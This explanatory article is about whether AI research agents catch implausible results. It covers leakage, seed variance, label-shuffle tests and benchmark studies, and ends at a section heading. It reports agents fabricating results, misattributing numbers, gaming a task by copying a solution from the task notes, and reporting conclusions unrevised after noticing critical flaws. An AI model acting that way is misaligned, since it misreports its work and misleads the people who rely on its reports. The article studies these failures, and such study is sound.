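# Whether AI research agents question implausibly good or bad results from their own runs

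## What makes a result implausible?

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results with little or no human help. Some of these results are too good, too fast, too flat or too poor to believe. A careful human researcher would look for a fault before reporting such a result. It matters whether agents do the same, because people who read an agent's report often never see the code or logs behind it, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*.

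The simplest research agents run a short loop. VentureBeat describes one such system, autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released as open source. The agent gets a training script and typically five minutes on a graphics processor. It reads the script, guesses at an improvement, edits the code, trains a model and checks the score. It keeps the edit if the score improves and reverts it otherwise. One overnight session ran 126 experiments. Fortune (2026) reports that some critics saw little in this beyond AutoML, the automated tuning that Google, Microsoft and other laboratories have used for years. But AutoML tends to pick its changes by random variation or evolutionary search, while the agent can read papers and form a hypothesis. More ambitious agents carry a study from the first idea to a written paper. The ones that Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined in *How Do Agents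 Fail on AutoResearch* took an average of 92 steps per task and finished by reviewing their own report. The full record of such work (messages, code, logs, data files, report) is called the agent's trajectory.

A run is one execution of an experiment. It produces metrics such as accuracy, running time, or loss, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. A model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so researchers keep part of the data, called the held-out test set, out of training and use it only to measure the finished model. Sometimes information about the test answers still reaches the model. This is called data leakage, and it raises the score without making the model better. In a simple case, the same photograph is in both the training files and the test files.

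Chance also affects a run's score. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, and a different seed usually gives a slightly different score. In a forum thread that simonpure started about autoresearch, a commenter pointed out that the last "kept improvement" on the project's plot was a change of seed from 42 to 137, which can improve a score only by chance.

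A result is implausible when a metric is so far from what prior knowledge suggests that an error is more likely than a real finding. Near-perfect accuracy is a familiar example. In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recalls a student whose simple model got 100% on a difficult task. He told the student that the cause was probably data contamination, where the model has been exposed to the test answers.

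A speedup can be just as suspicious. An agent might rewrite a piece of graphics-processor code and report that it runs 2,000 times faster, which is more than the hardware can deliver. A timer that stops before the processor has finished would produce that number. A metric that never changes is suspicious too. If the loss on a two-way classification task stays at 0.693 throughout training, that suggests training is changing nothing, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a model that gives each answer a probability of one half. A score can also fall below a trivial baseline, which is the score of a method that learns nothing useful. If 90% of the messages in a test set are ordinary mail, a program that labels everything "ordinary" scores 90%. A trained spam filter that scores 60% on the same messages has done worse than that program, perhaps because the labels no longer match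 the messages.

### The four steps of questioning

To question a result, an agent first has to notice that the number is odd. It then has to look for the cause rather than accept the first explanation it thinks of. Next, it has to act on what it finds by fixing the fault, repeating the run or dropping the claim. Finally, it has to report what happened, including any doubt it could not settle. An agent can fail at any one of these steps. If it completed each step 80% of the time, given that it had completed the earlier ones, it would complete all four only 41% of the time.

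In a chemistry example from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent was working out the structure of a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which measures how the atoms in a molecule respond to a magnetic field. The agent's proposed structure implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms at one position in the spectrum, but the experiment showed a signal from three at a slightly different position. The agent noted the discrepancy but still gave the same structure as its final answer.

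Agents can also investigate a result too superficially to find the problem. Researchers read 64 trajectories by hand for *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, and found that agents often took a limited check as proof of something broader, or accepted results as satisfactory despite evidence against them. In one case, the agent's own checking program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, but it did not cover four other experiments in the original plan that the agent had never scheduled. The agent kept trusting the program in later reviews. Missing runs are a different problem from an absurd number, but an agent that relies on an incomplete check can miss either.

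Agents often seem to notice a serious problem in their work without acting on it. Fei and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and scaffold (the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and order of work) on 100 tasks each. In 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5%, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its conclusion unrevised. In one of these runs, on forecasting heating and cooling loads, the agent worked out that its baseline was broken but did not make the one-line fix, and it opened its abstract with the wrong claim.

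The 82.5% figure comes from an AI judge, which agreed fairly well with human annotators (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Fei and colleagues consider the group of patterns that includes this one less certain than the others. The count also covers critical flaws of every kind, not only implausible numbers. It is therefore good evidence that agents can see a problem and carry on regardless, but it doesn't measure how often they ignore absurd scores.

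### Missed errors, invented numbers and gamed metrics

Three agents could each report a false 99% accuracy for different reasons. The first ran a real experiment in which test examples had leaked into training, and believed the score. The second made the score up. The third deliberately read the answers from a file because the task rewarded a high score. The three claims may look identical, but only the first agent had something to discover by questioning its result. The other two already had the information they needed to know that the score was invalid.

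Agents sometimes fabricate results, but the rate varies by model. Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3 of 100 trajectories each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, against 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Some numbers that look fabricated are real but misattributed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers that agents had written for *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. Simply searching the files for the value is not a reliable check, because such a search accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers.

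The team therefore built a program that tests whether the context of a claim points to the right source, and human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims that it certified. The program is useful, but it would not catch an error that the agent had missed. If leakage produces a score of 99%, the log of the correct run contains 99%, so the claim matches its source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that certification shows only that the recorded files support a number, not that the experiment was sound. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which tested three frontier agents across 13 areas of computer science, similarly distinguishes poor experimental rigour from fabricated results. It ranks poor rigour as the agents' chief weakness and treats fabrication as a further concern.

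Gaming is harder to separate from error, since both start from a real run with a real score. One task in the study by Fei and colleagues asked the agent to learn from example data how to solve a type of equation. The accompanying notes happened to state the exact solution for one case, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without fitting a model or opening the training data, and its error was close to zero. An agent that had accidentally trained on the test cases could have got much the same score. A reader can tell the two apart from the trajectory, where this agent wrote that it would use the solution because the notes gave it.

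The boundary between missing an error and gaming a result is not always clear. If an agent misses a leak in its own pipeline, then finds it and keeps the score because it is flattering, what began as a missed error has become closer to gaming. A reader who has only the final report may be unable to tell at which point things went wrong.

### Why a surprising number is often an error

Data analysts have a rule of thumb called Twyman's law, which Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) state in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* as "any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong". It is named after Tony Twyman, who spent more than fifty years measuring British radio and television audiences. He seems never to have written the law down, so the attribution seems to rest on other people's word. *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), a chapter of a textbook by Kohavi,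 Tang and Xu, credits him with it on that understanding and notes that several variants exist. Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014) describes his career in some detail but does not mention the law.

Some of the best evidence for the law comes from A/B tests, experiments in which a website shows different versions of a page to random groups of visitors. In *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test*, Kohavi (2023) writes that he invoked the law many times over extreme results at Microsoft and Airbnb, and that in "probably 9 out of 10" cases he and his colleagues found an issue that invalidated the result. This figure is his recollection rather than a count, but it is high, and he has seen tens of thousands of experiments.

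Kohavi and colleagues work through a published example in which an old web page converted 3 of its 82 visitors into customers and a new page converted 12 of 75, a 337% rise in the conversion rate. The p-value was 0.009, meaning that if the new page had made no difference, a gap at least that large would turn up less than once in a hundred tests. But the test was so small that it had only about a 3% chance of detecting an effect of realistic size, and even at the most successful company in their comparison, only a third of new ideas turn out to be real improvements. Combining these figures with Bayes' rule, they calculate a 63% probability that the result is a false positive. This calculation accounts only for chance, and software bugs can produce a 337% rise just as easily.

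Bugs are the larger worry with research agents, and the same reasoning covers them. Take 1,000 runs on some hard problem where good methods score around 80%. Stipulate that 1 run in the 1,000 is a real leap to 99% accuracy, and that 20 in the 1,000 contain a fault that yields such a score. An agent now sees 99%. The odds that it is looking at a fault are

$$\frac{P(\text{fault that gives }99\%)}{P(\text{real leap to }99\%)} = \frac{20/1000}{1/1000} = 20$$

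or 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95%. Nothing in this depends on the agent being careless. Faults can be quite rare, at 2% of runs, and still account for nearly all the spectacular scores, because real leaps are rarer.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on them. A score of 99% is no reason for alarm on a task where legitimate methods routinely reach it, such as reading clean handwritten digits. But the assumed fault rate is not unreasonable. Reiter notes that software engineers expect at least one bug per 100 lines even in well-tested commercial code, and research code gets far less testing. When he and his colleagues tried to reproduce experiments from five papers in a project called ReproHum, they found bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in every one. An odd result revealed some of these problems. Two systems had identical scores because of a bug in how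 the researchers had prepared the outputs for evaluation.

A score of 99% can pass a check and still be more likely to come from a fault than from a real improvement. Suppose the odds of a fault start at 20 to 1, and the check catches nine in ten faults and never rejects a real improvement. If the score passes, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of a fault. Passing a second check that catches nine in ten of the remaining faults would lower them to 1 to 5.

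An agent that keeps whichever run scores best is even worse off. At the same invented rates, a night of 126 independent runs has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁶) of including at least one fault that inflates the score, and about a 12% chance of including at least one real large improvement. If the agent only compares scores, it will keep the faulty result and build its next experiments on it.

A surprising number should still be investigated rather than discarded, because even real breakthroughs can look like errors at first. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi's slides for a 2014 conference paper, describes a redesigned Microsoft Office page on which clicks fell by 56%. The new version listed the price, so the people who clicked were more likely to buy. The click count was correct, but the obvious conclusion that the redesign had failed was wrong.

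### Hard ceilings

Some results are impossible, not just unlikely, because the data or the equipment sets a limit. Hardware limits speed. Arithmetic limits which values can occur. On 1,000 test items, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so a report of 95.37% must contain an error. Psychologists use the same idea in the GRIM test, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention, to catch averages that a given sample size cannot produce. Errors in the test labels set a less obvious limit.

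Take a test set with two possible answers per item, and let random mistakes flip 10% of the labels. A perfect predictor, one that always gives the true answer, now disagrees with the label on every flipped item, so it can expect to score 90%. A weaker predictor does worse. If it gives the true answer a fraction *a* of the time, it matches the label when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

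$$\text{expected score} = 0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.1 + 0.8a$$

This is never more than 0.9, whatever the method, because the flips are random and nothing in the items shows which labels are wrong.

Luck can push a score above 90%, but not by much. If each of 1,000 items has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, the standard deviation of a perfect predictor's score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about 0.95 percentage points. A score of 95% is therefore a little over five standard deviations above the 90% ceiling, which has a probability of less than one in ten million. Even taking the best of 126 independent tries would add only about two and a half standard deviations on average, for a score of roughly 92.5%.

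So an agent that sees 95% on this test set can conclude that either the noise estimate is wrong or information about the flipped labels has leaked to the model. Kohavi's slides give a similar example. Thousands of past experiments suggest that changes to a website move the number of sessions per user by about zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A reported gain of 2% is eight standard deviations out, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, and he advises invoking Twyman's law. He compares such a result to a claimed proof of P = NP, a famous open question in computer science, which an editor sends to a reviewer to find the bug. The label-noise ceiling is firmer than Kohavi's limit because it follows from how the test set was made, while his limit summarizes past experience and a new kind of change could in principle exceed it.

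Reiter cites a finding that around 10% of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark for language models, was wrong, but a score above 90% would not prove cheating. Mistakes in real answer keys are often systematic. If the people who labelled the training data made the same mistakes as the people who labelled the test data, a model can learn those mistakes without cheating and score above 90%. MMLU also has more than two options per question, and an ambiguous question may still have a guessable key. For a real dataset, a score above the ceiling is a reason to look closely, because the ceiling is exact only where the noise is random and its rate is known.

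### Why an ordinary number proves little

A number in the expected range usually doesn't show that the experiment was sound, because a fault won't necessarily produce an extreme score. The fault may shift the result by half a point, or leave the score unchanged but make it a measurement of the wrong thing.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs from before contain some fault. Of these, 20 give the 99% score, 60 fall in the expected range, and 20 are odd in some other way. Of the 900 sound runs, 1 is the real leap, 850 fall in the expected range, and 49 are somewhat off by chance.

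| Score | Sound runs | Faulty runs | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| In the expected range | 850 | 60 | 7% |
| Odd in some other way | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| All runs | 900 | 100 | 10% |

With these invented figures, the chance of a fault is 10% before the agent sees the score. A 99% score raises it to 95%, but an ordinary score only lowers it to about 7%, so the agent learns almost nothing from an ordinary score about whether its experiment works. Most of the faulty runs also have ordinary scores, which nobody would think to question. An agent that questioned every 99% score and no others would catch 20 faults and miss 80.

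A flawed run can also produce a plausible result. Fei and colleagues' judge found circular validation or a similar shortcut in 69% of the trajectories they studied. These shortcuts include testing a method on material where it could not have failed. The resulting numbers were often plausible and the reports well structured. An agent that questions its results can still end up with a plausible but wrong number. If it debugs only until the score looks right, the score will end up in the expected range whether or not bugs remain.

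## Which checks expose a false result?

An ordinary score is weak evidence that an experiment works, so researchers also use checks whose outcome they can predict. If the loss should start at 2.30 and it starts at 9, the program has a fault, whatever accuracy it reaches later. Several standard checks for neural networks come from *A recipe for training neural networks* (Karpathy, 2019), which starts from the observation that faulty training code seldom crashes. For example, a programmer might mirror some training images to get more variety and forget to swap their "left" and "right" labels. The network can learn to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answer for them, so it still works fairly well.

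The checks differ a lot in cost. Some take seconds, while a label shuffle can mean training the model a hundred times.

### Checks that take seconds or minutes

The cheapest check is to look at the loss before training starts. A classifier that has learned nothing should give every class the same probability, so with *k* classes its loss should be

$$-\ln(1/k) = \ln k$$

which is 2.303 for ten classes. A starting loss of 230 on a batch of 100 examples suggests that the code adds up the losses instead of averaging them. The expected value is different if the programmer has set the network to start from the true class frequencies, as Karpathy recommends for unbalanced data. With 10% positive examples and a network that starts by predicting 0.1 for each, the loss should start at 0.325 rather than 0.693. This check finds faults in the loss function and the last layer, but nothing that goes wrong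 once training begins. On a balanced two-way task, a loss of 0.693 is correct at step 0 and a bad sign at step 10,000.

Another quick check is to train the network on a handful of examples, as few as two, until it has memorised them. The loss should fall to the lowest possible value, often zero, and the predictions should match the labels exactly. If they don't, Karpathy advises stopping to find the bug. The code may be updating the wrong weights, for example, or none at all. But the check will still pass if the labels are wrong, because a network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones. It will also pass if test data have leaked into training, because it doesn't use the test data.

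Sometimes a model's output depends on parts of a batch that it should not use. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* describes a check that uses gradients, which measure how much each input affects each output. The programmer sets the loss to the output for a single example and computes the gradient at every input. Only that example's input should have a non-zero gradient. The same method can show whether a model that predicts the next word already has that word in its input, which an off-by-one error can cause. The check takes seconds, but it finds only leaks inside the network, not leaks in the data files.

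Trivial baselines also take little compute. Always predicting the most common class requires no training. An input-blind baseline needs one short run, in which the agent sets every input to zero, trains the model and measures its score. With no information in its inputs, this model can do no better than predict the most common class, and the real model should beat it. If the two scores are the same, the real model isn't using its input, perhaps because the code loads blank images. If the blind model scores much higher than always predicting the most common class would, it is getting the answers from something other than its inputs. These baselines can't expose leakage in the data, because a leaked feature raises the real model's score but not the blind model's, which makes the comparison look better than it should.

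### Reading the data and searching for duplicates

Reiter recommends spending an hour or two reading some of the data, the model's outputs and the evaluation results. One of his students did this before a shared task (a research competition on a common dataset) and found that much of the training data made no sense. They agreed that taking part would waste her time. Karpathy reads thousands of examples over several hours, and has found duplicates and corrupted labels this way. He also looks at the data immediately before it enters the network, because earlier steps in the code may have changed it.

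Reading a random sample usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If 10% of the items are faulty, a reader of 50 items has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one faulty item (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If 1% are faulty, the chance is only 39%. Other faults don't show in any single item. For example, a test row that also appears in the training set can look normal on its own.

A program can find exact copies by comparing the training and test files. Near-copies, such as the same photograph at two sizes, need a looser comparison. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) describes one that turns each image into a list of numbers and searches for its nearest neighbours. The paper covers 20 data splits from 7 popular image datasets. Every dataset had some of the same images in its training and test splits, and the leakage was as high as 10%.

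The agent can also use the number of copies to estimate how much they could raise the score. If a model gets 80% of new items and every memorised item right, and 10% of the test items are copies, it should score 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 100% = 82%. To score 99%, it would need copies to make up 95% of the test set. So an agent that gets 99% and then finds 10% duplicates has found a real fault, but that fault probably doesn't explain the score.

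A search for copies misses test items that are closely related to training items but not identical. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) cites a study of medical scans in which having neighbouring slices of the same scan in both the training and test sets inflated accuracy by up to 30%. Listing the patients, speakers or other sources in each set shows whether any are in both. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) gives some signs of this kind of leakage: unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and classes that the model never confuses.

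### Removing the strongest feature

Some leaks come from a single column of the data. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure from patient records. One of its features was whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. Doctors prescribe those drugs after the diagnosis, so the model would not have this information about a new patient.

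To check for a feature that leaks the answer, the agent can remove the feature the model relies on most and retrain. In many sound datasets, several features carry part of the signal, so the score should drop only a little. If it falls from 99% to 80%, the agent should find out when and why someone recorded that feature. Training on the suspect feature alone is a useful second test, because a feature that scores 97% by itself on a hard problem may encode the answer.

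The retrained score can't show whether the feature is legitimate. Some legitimate features are very predictive, and Kapoor and Narayanan stress that judging this takes knowledge of the subject. The check can also miss a leak that is present in two columns. If the records contain both the drug's name and the prescription date, removing one leaves the other, and the score hardly changes.

Training on data from after the period being predicted can cause a similar problem, even when no column looks suspicious. For example, a model that predicts next year's sales should not train on data from the year after. The usual test is cross-validation, which divides the data at random into parts and tests on each part in turn. Random division mixes past and future, so the researcher has to split by date to expose the fault. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect in AUC, the probability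 that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On datasets that did change over time, mixing past and future raised AUC by 0.023 on average, which is too small an increase to look implausible.

### Fresh seeds

Suppose a new method scores 0.6 points higher than an old one, and each method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one run per method, the gain means very little, because two runs of the same method would differ by at least 0.6 points about 40% of the time. To find out whether the gain is real, the agent runs both methods with *n* fresh seeds each and divides the average gain by its standard error:

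$$t = \frac{0.6}{0.5\sqrt{2/n}}$$

If the average gain and the spread stay the same, a standard t-test gives these results:

| Seeds per method | Standard error | t | p-value | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.22 | −0.5 to 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 2.68 | 0.015 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

With three seeds, the new method could easily be worse than the old one, but with ten it is probably better, though perhaps only slightly. It would take at least seven seeds per method to bring the p-value below 0.05.

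The agent has to report the average, not the best run. With this spread, the best of ten seeds beats the average by about 0.77 points, more than the whole claimed gain. Roth tested this on a large collection of tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Picking the best of ten seeds raised AUC by 0.045 on average and improved the score on 92% of the datasets. The effect disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows. Roth counts this as a form of leakage, and fresh seeds do expose it, because a lucky draw doesn't repeat.

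Fresh seeds can't expose a leak in the data, because the leak is there in every run. If a leaked feature lifts a model from 80% to 95%, ten seeds will average about 95% with a standard error of only 0.16 points, which makes the false result look more certain. Reshuffling the split between training and test data doesn't help much either, since almost any random split of a dataset full of duplicates will put copies of the same example on both sides.

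Karpathy recommends a fixed seed while debugging, so that the same code gives the same result twice. This helps to find bugs, but it can't show whether a gain depends on luck. Outsiders often can't repeat an AI research system's run. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 such systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

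### The label shuffle

In a label shuffle, the agent randomly reassigns the answers in the dataset and repeats the whole pipeline. No method can predict random labels, so the score should drop to chance, which is 50% for two equally common classes. The agent does this *m* times and counts the number of shuffled runs, *b*, that match or beat the real score. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

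If none of 99 shuffled scores is as high as the real one, p is 1/100, or 0.01. With only 19 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.05.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why the formula adds 1 to both *b* and *m*. If the features have nothing to do with the labels, the real labels are one more random arrangement. The real score is then equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks in the top *b* + 1 is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The more obvious formula, *b*/*m*, makes false positives too common. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, 2 of every 21 experiments with no real effect (9.5%) would count as discoveries. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a zero by chance alone, and no later correction for the number of tests would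 remove them.

The label shuffle is good for finding faults in the pipeline. Suppose an agent has 10,000 measurements for each of 100 patients, all of them random noise, and half the patients are labeled "ill" at random. The agent picks the 20 measurements that best match the labels across all 100 patients, then splits the patients into training and test sets. Some measurements will match the labels well by luck. Because the agent included the test patients when choosing, the chosen measurements also match the labels in the test set, and a simple classifier can score about 90% there even though the measurements have no real relationship to the labels.

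The agent then shuffles the labels and repeats every step, including the choice of measurements. It finds 20 new measurements that happen to match the shuffled labels, and again scores about 90%. If 47 of 99 shuffled runs match or beat the real score, p is 48/100, or 0.48, so the real score is no better than chance would produce.

A label-shuffling test works only if the agent repeats the selection step after each shuffle. If the agent keeps the 20 measurements it originally selected, they no longer match the shuffled labels, so the shuffled scores fall to 50%, p comes out at 0.01, and the faulty result passes. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends repeating the whole procedure, including training, after each shuffle. Shuffling only the test labels shows whether one particular classifier beats chance, while retraining after each shuffle shows whether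 the procedure can learn anything.

The agent should look at the shuffled scores as well as the p-value. Suppose the measurements contain some real signal, so that the real run scores 99% while the shuffled runs score 90%. No shuffled run reaches 99%, so p is again 0.01. But a sound pipeline could not score 90% on random labels, so there must be a fault.

The label shuffle usually misses leaks in the data. In the blood-pressure example, shuffling breaks the link between the drug and the diagnosis, so the shuffled scores fall to chance and p is small. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) says the test assesses whether a classifier has found a real class structure in the data. The link between drug and diagnosis is real, but the drug information isn't available when the model has to make its prediction.

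Duplicate rows pass the shuffle check for a similar reason. If a row is in both the training and test sets, the shuffle will often give its two copies different labels, so memorising one no longer helps with the other. But the check can catch copies made by the pipeline itself if the labels are shuffled before the copying. Researchers sometimes copy examples of a rare class to balance a dataset, and if they do this before splitting it, copies end up in both sets. A shuffle at the very start gives each original row a random label that all its copies inherit, so memorising still works and the shuffled scores stay above chance.

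### Shuffling whole groups

Shuffling labels can also expose leakage between related items. Wadduwage and colleagues studied biomedical datasets in which thousands of cells or spectra come from only a few patients, mice or bacterial strains. A network can learn to recognise each mouse and remember its label. An ordinary shuffle wouldn't reveal this, because it gives each cell its own random label and so leaves no single label per mouse to remember. The team instead shuffled the labels by mouse, so all cells from one mouse shared a label.

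They first tried this on images of handwritten digits, with 0–4 in one group and 5–9 in the other, to see whether a network could detect a rotation they had applied to one group. With no rotation, a network still sorted the images with 98.5% accuracy, because it could recognise each digit and remember its group. When they reassigned whole digits to new groups, the network learned the new groups about as well (p = 0.91). When they rotated one group by 10° or more, p was 0.008 or lower.

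However, a high p-value doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. Another type of network gave a p-value of 0.34 at a rotation of 45°, although the rotation was plainly there. Having few independent groups also limits how low a p-value can go. On a task that separated drug-resistant from non-resistant bacteria, three networks scored 70–80% with p-values between 0.8 and 1.0, but the task had so few independent specimens that p could not have fallen below 0.1 even for a perfect finding.

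The test can be slow, since every shuffle needs a new training run. One of the team's tests took almost 11 hours. Training only a small part of the network each time, on top of features it had already learned without labels, cut this to about 23 minutes, though accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%.

### Which check to run first

It usually makes sense to run quick checks before slow ones. Roughly from quickest to slowest, the checks are looking at the starting loss, training on a small batch, comparing against trivial baselines, searching for duplicates, reading for an hour, removing a feature, rerunning with fresh seeds and shuffling the labels. The order depends on the kind of result and on the project, because a hundred shuffles of a tiny model can take less time than one run of a large one.

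| Implausible result | First check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect accuracy on a hard task | Duplicate search, then removal of the strongest feature | Most test items have copies, or the score drops sharply without one feature |
| High accuracy from few rows and many features | Label shuffle of the whole pipeline | Shuffled scores stay above chance |
| High accuracy on many samples from few patients | Search for patients in both sets | The same patients are in both |
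| Loss that never moves | Training on one small batch | The network can't memorise it |
| Score below a trivial baseline | Reading predictions beside their labels | Labels are swapped or off by one row |
| Small gain over an older method | Fresh seeds for both methods | The gain disappears |
| Identical scores from two systems | Comparing their outputs item by item | Both scores come from the same outputs |
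| Speedup beyond the hardware's limit | Timing again, with the timer waiting for the processor to finish | The speedup disappears |

If the first check finds no error in a flat or poor result, the agent can run a positive control, which tests a case where an effect is known to exist.

The size of an unexpected change in score can also help identify its cause. Roth ran 29 experiments on 2,047 datasets, and most of the experiments compared a correct procedure with the same procedure plus one deliberate leak. Rescaling the features with the test data included, a textbook example of leakage, changed AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores added 0.040. The largest effects, which came from heavy duplication, were not much above 0.07. So if an agent sees AUC jump from 0.75 to 0.99 and finds that it rescaled the data too early, it should fix that and keep looking. Roth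 used only tabular data, and none of his experiments added a feature recorded after the outcome, which could produce a much larger jump.

### How often human researchers miss these faults

Human researchers often publish results that these checks would have called into question. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors in research that uses machine learning, from 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported data leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. Their project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers from 30 fields when they updated the count in May 2024.

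Twenty of the 41 reviews in the later count also give the number of papers examined. Across those 20 reviews, 560 of 1,014 papers had errors, or 55%. The rate ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one review of brain imaging to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. The 55% figure is not an estimate for science as a whole, because researchers are more likely to review a field where they suspect problems. Still, an agent that misses a leak is making a mistake that is common in published work.

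These figures count errors, not skipped checks, and there is less evidence on the checks. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had shared their complete code and data. Nine compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One paper, with only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set, reported an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than those it was compared with.

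Researchers often skip simple arithmetic checks and known fixes. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a review of 100 highly cited papers on medical images, about 30% of which reported performance figures that contradicted each other. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular dataset on customers who leave a telephone company, notes that the fix for leaks during data preparation is well known but rarely appears in published code.

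The civil-war papers are the closest parallel to an agent getting an implausible result. Four of the 12 reported near-perfect predictions and claimed that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. All four had leakage, and all had appeared in leading political science journals. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. According to the project page, nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers alone.

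## Do agents notice false results planted by experimenters?

Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors in the civil-war papers by going through the code. Nobody knows how many similar errors remain in the journals, or therefore what share of them authors and reviewers catch. The same problem arises with agents at work on real projects. If an agent questions 5 of its 200 results, it may have caught every false one or hardly any.

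Experimenters can plant a false result or corrupt a data file, give the material to the agent and record what it does. Because they know which cases contain a fault, they can count the faults the agent misses as well as those it catches. They can also include cases with the same task and instructions but no planted fault, and count how often the agent reports a problem anyway.

These counts give the hit rate, which is the share of false results that the agent flags or reruns, and the false-alarm rate, which is the same share for valid results. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 results, 100 of them false, and reruns 30% of the false ones and 5% of the valid ones.

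| | Reruns | Accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False results | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Valid results | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All results | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The agent catches 30 of the 100 false results and unnecessarily repeats 45 of the 900 valid studies. Its hit rate is 30%, and it is six times as likely to rerun a false result as a valid one, so it tells them apart better than chance. An agent that reran 30% of its results at random would also catch about 30 false ones, but it would repeat about 270 valid studies. One that reran everything would have a hit rate of 100%. Because the hit rate doesn't count unnecessary reruns, some studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of valid results that the agent accepts. Here it is (30% + 95%)/2, or 62.5%. Rerunning results at random gives about 50%, whatever share is rerun.

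Experimenters often plant faults at a higher rate than faults occur in real research, which makes an agent's warnings look more useful than they would be in practice. If only 10 of 1,000 results were false, an agent that flags 30% of false results and 5% of valid ones would catch 3 false results and repeat about 50 valid studies.

The agent also needs some way to find out that a result is false. *SSCBench* (2026), a test design for agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings, records whether the agent receives evidence of a planted fault before it first relies on the faulty information. If it doesn't, its failure to notice the fault is weak evidence of how carefully it works.

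### False results in a simulated project

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into simulated research projects. GPT-5 Pro converted each paper into a "research tree", which lists the paper's topic, subtopics, studies and results, and records which subtopics depend on which others. GPT-5 Pro then checked the content of each tree, Gemini 3 Pro checked the dependencies, and a manual review dealt with the problems they flagged.

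The agent sees the topic and proposes a subtopic. A program looks for the closest match in the tree and gives a hint if nothing is close enough. The fourth hint gives the right answer, so the agent can't get stuck. The agent then proposes a study in the same way. The program describes the study the paper's researchers ran and gives its result in a few lines of text.

Each study also has a prewritten false result, which the program returns at random with a probability that the experimenter sets in steps of 10 percentage points. A false result had to contradict the paper, be subtle enough to deceive, and be unable to support the right conclusion. One paper found that ketamine activates certain young neurons in mice. An invented example of a false result for that study is that ketamine had no effect on those neurons.

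After every result, the agent chooses whether to redo the study, explore a new subtopic or draw a conclusion. Cui counts a false result as noticed only if the agent chooses to redo the study immediately afterwards. The models were o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all released in 2025.

The agents generally asked for more repeats as the share of false results rose, and they asked for far more after false results than after valid ones. Cui also showed the models the false results outside the projects and asked directly whether each statement was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time. Inside the projects, the hit rate could be even lower. Cui concludes that models are weak at spotting anomalies and get worse in a long project, because they focus on progress and a coherent story and neglect checking.

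### Why a hit rate below 50% can still beat guessing

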